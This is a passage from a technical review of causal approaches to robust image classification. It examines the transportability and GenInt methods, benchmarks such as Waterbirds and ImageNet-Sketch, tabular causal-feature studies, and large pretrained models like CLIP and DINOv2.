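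A second branch receives a "bag" of small patches from a picture without their arrangement, which removes most of the overall shape but preserves colour, texture and background. The patches pass through three random convolution layers, and a two-layer network combines the result with R to predict the label. For Coloured MNIST, Mao and colleagues omit the convolution layers.

At test time, the method draws ten samples of R from the test picture and takes the patches from 256 randomly chosen training pictures. It averages the predictions from all 2,560 combinations and picks the category with the highest average.

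Suppose the network gives these probabilities of "waterbird":

| Shape, from the test picture | Water patches | Land patches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Landbird | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

If the patches come from each bird's own background, the network misclassifies both unusual cases. It gives the waterbird on land a waterbird score of 0.40 and the landbird on water a score of 0.60. Averaging over equally common backgrounds changes these scores to 0.69 and 0.31, so both answers become correct. The margins depend on how common each background is. About 26% of the Waterbirds training pictures have water backgrounds, and with those weights the averages are 0.55 and 0.17.

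The example works because the network takes the background only from the patches. Mao and colleagues argue that a small network will do this, since also getting the background from R would not reduce the training error. But it would not increase the error either, so nothing in training prevents the network from using both. If the network also gets the waterbird's land background from R, its outputs might be 0.70 with water patches and 0.10 with land patches. These average 0.40, so the answer is still wrong.

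The 2022 paper describes two ways of drawing the training pairs. In the text on the network's design, R and the patches come from the same picture, but Algorithm 1 pairs R with patches from a random picture of the same category. The background in R is new evidence if the pictures differ, whereas it only repeats what the patches show if they are the same. This is because two waterbird pictures with water are better evidence than one. Training on different pictures would therefore encourage the network to use the background in R, which averaging can't remove. The released code should show which procedure Mao and colleagues used.

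### Coloured digits again

Coloured MNIST is the only dataset on which both of Vondrick's methods have results. The table also includes Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), the method in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020). RSC mutes the most predictive features during training, which forces the network to use others. The "single pass" ablation uses the same trained network as the full method but makes one prediction instead of averaging several.

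| Method | Colours as in training | Pairing broken | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.5% | 8.3% | 91.2 |
| RSC | 96.6% | 20.6% | 76.0 |
| GenInt | 58.5% | 29.6% | 28.9 |
| Transportability, single pass | 97.4% | 38.8% | 58.6 |
| Transportability, averaged | 82.9% | 51.4% | 31.5 |

With the pairing broken, the full method beats ERM by 43.1 points. The single pass accounts for 30.5 of these and averaging for 12.6. The single pass uses a VAE representation as well as the patch branch, so the 30.5 points don't all come from the patch branch. An ordinary classifier trained on the VAE representation would separate their contributions, but Mao and colleagues don't report one.

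The transportability method is much more accurate than GenInt in both columns. This may be partly because GenInt's classifier trained only on generated digits, which kept its accuracy low even with familiar colours.

The drop in the last column is a direct check on the causal claim. By the derivation, P(y|do(x)) depends only on the digit's shape, so a classifier that computed it would be equally accurate whether or not the colours matched. But the full method's accuracy drops by 31.5 points. At test time the patches come only from other pictures, so the test picture's colour can affect the answer only through R. The network must be taking colour from R, and selective prediction fails even on this simple dataset.

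Averaging also lowers accuracy with familiar colours, from 97.4% to 82.9%. Some loss is normal when a classifier ignores a spurious cue, but shape alone is enough to classify almost all MNIST digits, so a classifier that really used shape would not lose this much.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of each type of bird has the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show waterbirds on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

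Mao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 52.0% for ERM, 71.6% for a single pass and 77.9% with averaging. Here too, the single pass provides most of the gain, adding 19.6 points, while averaging adds another 6.3. Accuracy on familiar data falls only slightly, from 97.3% for ERM to 96.8% for the full method.

They also compare their result with 76.9% for group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO), which they call the state of the art. GDRO minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, so it needs a background label for every training picture. The 76.9% matches what Sagawa and colleagues got with standard regularization, meaning the usual limits on how closely a network fits its training data. Sagawa and colleagues' main point was that GDRO needs much stronger regularization. It reached 84.6% with a stronger penalty on large weights, 86.0% with training stopped after one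 epoch, and 90.5% with the strong penalty plus an adjustment for group size. A full search over settings gave 91.4%. Simply sampling the four groups equally often gave 88.0%.

The transportability method scores 13.5 points below a well-tuned GDRO, rather than one point above it, though a lower score is reasonable for a method that doesn't use background labels. The ERM baseline is also somewhat low. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from ERM with standard settings and 63.7% after tuning, which would reduce the method's gain over ERM from 25.9 points to 17.9 or 14.2.

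The method may also have benefited indirectly from the background labels. In Sagawa and colleagues' validation set, each type of bird appears equally often against water and land backgrounds. Mao and colleagues chose the model with the highest validation accuracy. If they used the same validation set, they chose the model partly for how well it handled unusual backgrounds.

The ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues also bear on whether confounding is the problem. Their ERM network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on the worst test group was only 60.0%. It had fitted the unusual cases without learning anything general from them. A shortage of such examples could explain this without a hidden common cause.

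### Photographs, drawings and sketches

The ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge puts objects on backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier, so it tests reliance on backgrounds more directly than the GenInt experiments do. The transportability method improves accuracy only slightly on this test. With the self-supervised network MoCo-v2, accuracy rises from 14.59% for ERM to 17.04% for a single pass and 18.02% with averaging. With SimCLR it rises from 27.73% to 28.44% and 29.41%, and with SWAV from 20.00% to 20.25% and 20.42%.

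ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons and similar depictions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. MoCo-v2, SWAV and SimCLR are self-supervised, while the ResNets learned from labels.

| Test set and representation | ERM | RSC | Single pass | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendition, MoCo-v2 | 26.92% | 26.14% | 25.96% | 28.70% |
| Rendition, SWAV | 31.77% | 30.47% | 30.32% | 33.32% |
| Rendition, SimCLR | 37.82% | 34.06% | 35.74% | 38.25% |
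| Rendition, ResNet50 | 25.02% | 33.34% | 30.96% | 32.22% |
| Rendition, ResNet152 | 30.53% | 37.86% | 34.94% | 36.07% |
| Rendition, ResNet101-2x | 31.44% | 35.50% | 35.82% | 36.70% |
| Sketch, MoCo-v2 | 17.29% | 16.43% | 14.11% | 19.09% |
| Sketch, SWAV | 21.51% | 21.03% | 17.26% | 22.48% |
| Sketch, SimCLR | 27.43% | 19.26% | 24.90% | 29.51% |
| Sketch, ResNet50 | 14.45% | 22.54% | 19.19% | 22.57% |
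| Sketch, ResNet152 | 18.53% | 26.60% | 24.61% | 27.07% |
| Sketch, ResNet101-2x | 19.92% | 26.38% | 25.07% | 27.41% |

The full method beats ERM in all twelve rows. It gains 5 to 9 points with the ResNets, and a single pass provides more than half of that gain. With the self-supervised networks, a single pass is worse than ERM every time, but averaging more than makes up the loss, for a final gain of 0.4 to 2.1 points.

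RSC scores higher than the transportability method on Rendition, by 1.1 points with ResNet50 and 1.8 with ResNet152. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks trained on labels may have lost some of the causal information, which would violate the sufficient representation assumption. That may be so, but their method also gains most over ERM with these networks.

The smaller differences in this table deserve little weight, and the 0.03-point lead over RSC on Sketch with ResNet50 is effectively a tie. Neither test set has a separate validation split, so Mao and colleagues report the best accuracy reached on the evaluation data, which makes the scores somewhat too high. They also give no error bars.

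Averaging is more accurate than the single pass in every comparison in the paper where the setting changes. This is unlikely to be chance, but the gain may not come from removing confounding. The single pass presumably uses the test picture's own patches, since it would be unlikely to reach 97.4% on familiar coloured digits with random ones. On Sketch, those patches are fragments of line drawings, unlike any the patch branch was trained on. Averaging replaces them with patches from ordinary photographs, and this alone could explain why it helps more on Sketch than on Rendition for every representation. One could test this by giving the patch branch the same typical set of photographic patches every time. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not come from averaging over contexts.

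## Is a causal method needed for robust recognition?

Both of Vondrick's papers assume that a classifier should use only the features that cause the label. Neither method fully achieves this, so their results can't show whether the assumption is right. Later theory and experiments by other groups test it more directly.

### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim reject the belief that causal features are always desirable and that spurious ones should always go, although Bareinboim had co-written the 2022 paper. They ask instead whether a representation is transportable. Suppose φ turns an input X into a representation, and we want to predict a yes-or-no label from it in a new setting:

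l(r) = P*(Y = 1 | φ(X) = r).

We have labelled data from other settings but none from the new one. The representation is transportable if those data and the assumed causal graphs determine l(r) for every r.

A representation can fail this test even when every feature in it is causal. In one of their examples, several yes-or-no features cause the label in the same way everywhere, but settings differ in which features are common. The representation records only how many features are present. Suppose there are two features, and the label is positive 90% of the time when only the first is present and 20% when only the second is. If the count is one, the correct probability can be anywhere from 20% to 90%, depending on how common each feature is in the new setting. A representation that records each feature separately avoids this problem.

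In another example, spurious features improve the predictions. Only X₁ causes the label, while X₂, X₃ and X₄ are merely associated with it. One source of data shares with the new setting the way Y and X₂ depend on X₁ and X₃. Another shares the way X₄ depends on everything else. Multiplying the two pieces gives

P*(y,x₂,x₄|x₁,x₃) = P¹(y,x₂|x₁,x₃) P²(x₄|y,x₁,x₂,x₃),

where the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the sources. This is enough to predict the label in the new setting using the spurious features as well as X₁. In simulations, ERM on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing, even with more data. A classifier that used X₁ alone did better, and one built on the formula did better still as the data grew.

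The formula requires knowing which mechanisms the settings share. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that if every feature's mechanism might have changed, their richer representation is no longer transportable. This applies to the 2022 paper, whose selection node points at the whole image. The theory therefore refutes the general rule about causal features, but it doesn't show that dropping nuisance factors was wrong under the 2022 paper's assumptions.

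### Causal columns against all columns

Tabular data allow a direct test because each column is a named feature that researchers can classify as causal or not. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt ran this test on 16 datasets. According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), their models that used every column did better overall than those restricted to causal or arguably causal columns, on both familiar and out-of-distribution data.

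Reddy and colleagues then ran their own comparison on datasets that cover outcomes such as food stamp receipt and hospital readmission. They compared a conservative set of causal columns, a larger set that adds arguably causal ones, and all columns. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, and the neural network both use ERM. V-REx penalizes differences in error between environments. The table gives average accuracy on OOD data:

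| Method | Causal | Causal and arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| GDRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| V-REx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

Every method is least accurate when it uses only the strictly causal columns. Adding the arguably causal columns raises accuracy by 1.8 to 6.9 points, but adding the rest lowers it slightly for three of the five methods. The evidence against using only strictly causal columns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using all of them.

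The causal columns don't make accuracy more stable either. XGBoost loses 11.3 points between familiar and OOD data with only the causal columns, compared with 8.2 with all columns. The neural network, GDRO and IRM also lose more with only the causal columns, though the difference is under half a point for the neural network and IRM. These scores are averages over five random configurations of each method, which may partly explain why IRM and V-REx do so badly.

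Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden confounding. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but the dataset doesn't record those policies. A column that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about them. In simulated data, adding such columns reduced the error.

Their measurements of real data support this explanation less well. They use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, to estimate how much the relation between the columns and the outcome changes across environments. For food stamps they report 2.118, but mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed one bit. The accuracy results don't depend on this estimate.

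The tabular results are most relevant to photographs in which the object is small, dark or blurred and the new setting resembles the old one. In those cases, a kitchen background may be worth using as evidence of a ladle. A table usually lacks many of the outcome's causes, and other columns can partly stand in for them. A clear photograph usually contains everything a person needs to name the object, so the background adds less. The differences between states in the tabular data are also probably milder than the reversed backgrounds in a test such as Waterbirds.

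### Other ways to intervene on images

GenInt depends on directions that BigGAN happens to provide, and each may change several things at once. Counterfactual Generative Networks, which Sauer and Geiger developed at about the same time, separate an object's shape, its texture and the background, so that each can vary while the others stay fixed.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues cite both methods in *Learning Causal Representation for Training Cross-Domain Pose Estimator via Generative Interventions*, but they generate features rather than images. Their task is to locate the joints of a body or hand in three dimensions, and blurry generated images would make the joints hard to place. Their generator takes a pose and random noise, and learns to produce features that another network can't distinguish from those of real images in a different dataset. The pose estimator trains on real and generated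 features, with a penalty for differences between the two distributions. Zhang and colleagues report the best results on most of their test sets. Unlike GenInt, the method needs unlabelled images from other settings.

Text-to-image models let the user name the change. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, used Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a photo taken at night". They don't cite Vondrick's papers, but they too treat generated images as approximate interventions. They trained classifiers on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches or cartoons. They also tried retrieval, which uses the same prompts to find existing images in Stable Diffusion's training data. These are the average accuracies of a ResNet-50:

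| Training images | PACS | OfficeHome | NICO++ | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 61.96% | 61.94% | 69.95% | 25.26% |
| With edited originals | 76.43% | 64.66% | 71.12% | 31.94% |
| With images generated from text alone | 83.72% | 67.63% | 71.54% | 40.77% |
| With retrieved images | 82.90% | 70.14% | 70.42% | 31.07% |

Changing the setting of an existing image is the closest of these to an intervention, but generating a new image from text works better on all four datasets. Retrieved images are best on OfficeHome and nearly as good as generated ones on PACS. This suggests much of the benefit comes from the variety of images on the web, whether a generator has learned from them or a search engine finds them. But generation beats retrieval by almost 10 points on DomainNet.

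The prompts describe the kinds of pictures in the test, which could make the comparison with ordinary training unfair. When Yuan and colleagues checked this by leaving the test domain out of the prompts, accuracy with edited images on PACS fell only from 76.43% to 76.03%. But Stable Diffusion's own training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so the test pictures were still less novel than they would have been for GenInt.

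Yuan and colleagues also used ImageNet-9 to measure how much a ResNet-18 relied on backgrounds. They compared its accuracy when each object had a background from its own category with its accuracy when the background came from a random category. The gap was 12.5 points with ordinary training, 6.2 with text-generated images and 6.3 with retrieved ones.

With text-generated images, the gap between accuracy on matching and random backgrounds shrank, but accuracy on random backgrounds also fell, from 73.5% to 69.6%. The gap shrank only because accuracy on matching backgrounds fell even more. PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals, had the highest accuracy on random backgrounds, 79.8%, though its gap stayed at 12.2 points. A classifier can therefore rely less on the background without becoming more accurate when the background is misleading.

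Retrieval did poorly on a test in which hair colour correlated with gender. A model with ordinary training lost 22.3 points when the correlation reversed. Retrieved images reduced the drop only to 20.7 points, while images generated from text reduced it to 8.8. A generator seems most useful when unusual combinations are hard to find in existing image collections.

If the training set already contains enough unusual combinations, rebalancing it may be sufficient. In *Feature Matching Intervention*, Li and Xie (2025) first train an ordinary classifier and assume that it has learned the spurious feature. They train a second classifier on a subset in which the first one's predictions are independent of the label. For example, a training set might have 100 pictures of brooms and 100 of ladles, with 95% of each showing the object in its usual room. If the first classifier uses only the room, the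 balanced subset has five brooms and five ladles from each type of room, or 20 pictures in all. The method therefore discards most of the data when the correlation is strong. It can't work on the Coloured MNIST set from the GenInt experiments, because no digit there appears on another digit's colours.

### Front-door adjustment by style transfer

The transportability method represents context with patches from other pictures. Nguyen and colleagues instead repaint the test picture in the styles of several training pictures and average the predictions. They cite the 2022 paper for the general point that causal relations stay stable across settings, not as the source of their method. An earlier method, CICF, also applied front-door adjustment to the same problem.

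Their experiments separate the effect of the repainted pictures from the effect of the causal formula. On PACS, with a ResNet-18 trained on three kinds of picture and tested on the fourth, ordinary training scores 79.5%. Adding repainted pictures as plain data augmentation raises this to 84.8%. Using the causal formula in training raises it to 84.9%, and also using it at test time raises it to 86.8%. Augmentation therefore accounts for 5.3 points of the 7.3-point gain.

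Averaging at test time adds the last 1.9 points, but this gain doesn't show that the formula removes confounding. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that repainting helps because it gives an unfamiliar picture a style that the classifier already knows, which would help even without a confounder. Averaging predictions over several versions of a picture can also reduce random errors.

### Large pretrained models

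By 2021, a model with no explicit causal method had far surpassed the scores in both of Vondrick's papers. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with GenInt's best result of 39.4%. It also scored 88.9% on ImageNet-Rendition and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, where the transportability method's best results were 38.3% and 29.5%. ImageNet accuracy alone doesn't explain CLIP's ObjectNet score, because a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%, scored 32.6% on ObjectNet.

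This comparison of methods is confounded because CLIP used about 300 times as many training images as ImageNet provides, a different network, and captions instead of category labels. Its training data also included drawings and sketches, so those test sets differed less from what it was trained on. The scores show that broad pretraining can improve robustness much more than either causal method did, but not whether a causal method would make a pretrained model more robust.

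Large collections may also help by weakening the link between objects and their backgrounds, which fits the causal account. If brooms appear in kitchens, gardens, drawings and advertisements, they are less closely tied to hallways. This variety has some of the same effect as randomizing the backgrounds.

*Bridge* better tests what a causal method adds, because it compares the same pretrained model with and without one. It adds a module based on front-door adjustment to frozen vision models and trains the resulting detectors to find objects. Pretrained models can still pick up spurious correlations when they learn a new task. A detector built on DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images, mistook a bicycle near a person for a rider after further training on about 3,000 street scenes.

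The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3:

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with Bridge | DINOv3 | DINOv3 with Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cameras | 51.8 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Added fog | 52.8 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 61.6 |
| Artistic images | 65.4 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Street scenes, varied weather | 40.8 | 44.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
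| Drone images, varied weather | 42.2 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 48.4 |

Bridge improves both models on every test, so such additions still help pretrained models. But it adds 3.4 to 5.4 points to DINOv2 and only 0.6 to 3.9 to DINOv3. On four of the five tests, switching to plain DINOv3 helps more than adding Bridge to DINOv2. The choice of pretrained model also matters, since a detector built on SAM, a large model for outlining objects, scores only 40.3 on the artistic images.

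The gains also probably do not come from front-door adjustment. The formula averages over other training images, so the average should be the same for every test image. Bridge approximates this average by projecting the test image's own features onto a small set of learned vectors, which is closer to filtering the features than to averaging over contexts. In the fog test with DINOv3, this projection alone accounts for 3.2 of the 3.9-point gain. An earlier front-door module, which the Bridge team rebuilt for comparison, scored below plain DINOv3 on three of the five tests.

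### Checking the reasons as well as the answers

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a model gets an answer right. In Doubly Right Object Recognition (CVPR 2023), Mao, Vondrick and colleagues presented a benchmark that requires a model to give both the right category and the right reason for it. They found that CLIP often named the category correctly but gave a wrong reason.

To improve the reasons, they used a language model to generate explanations for each category, built an image dataset around them, and trained a prompt that adapts CLIP to choose better explanations. This makes the model's explanations easier to check, but a correct explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could select "it has bristles" as the reason for labeling an object a broom, even if the label depended on the hallway around it.
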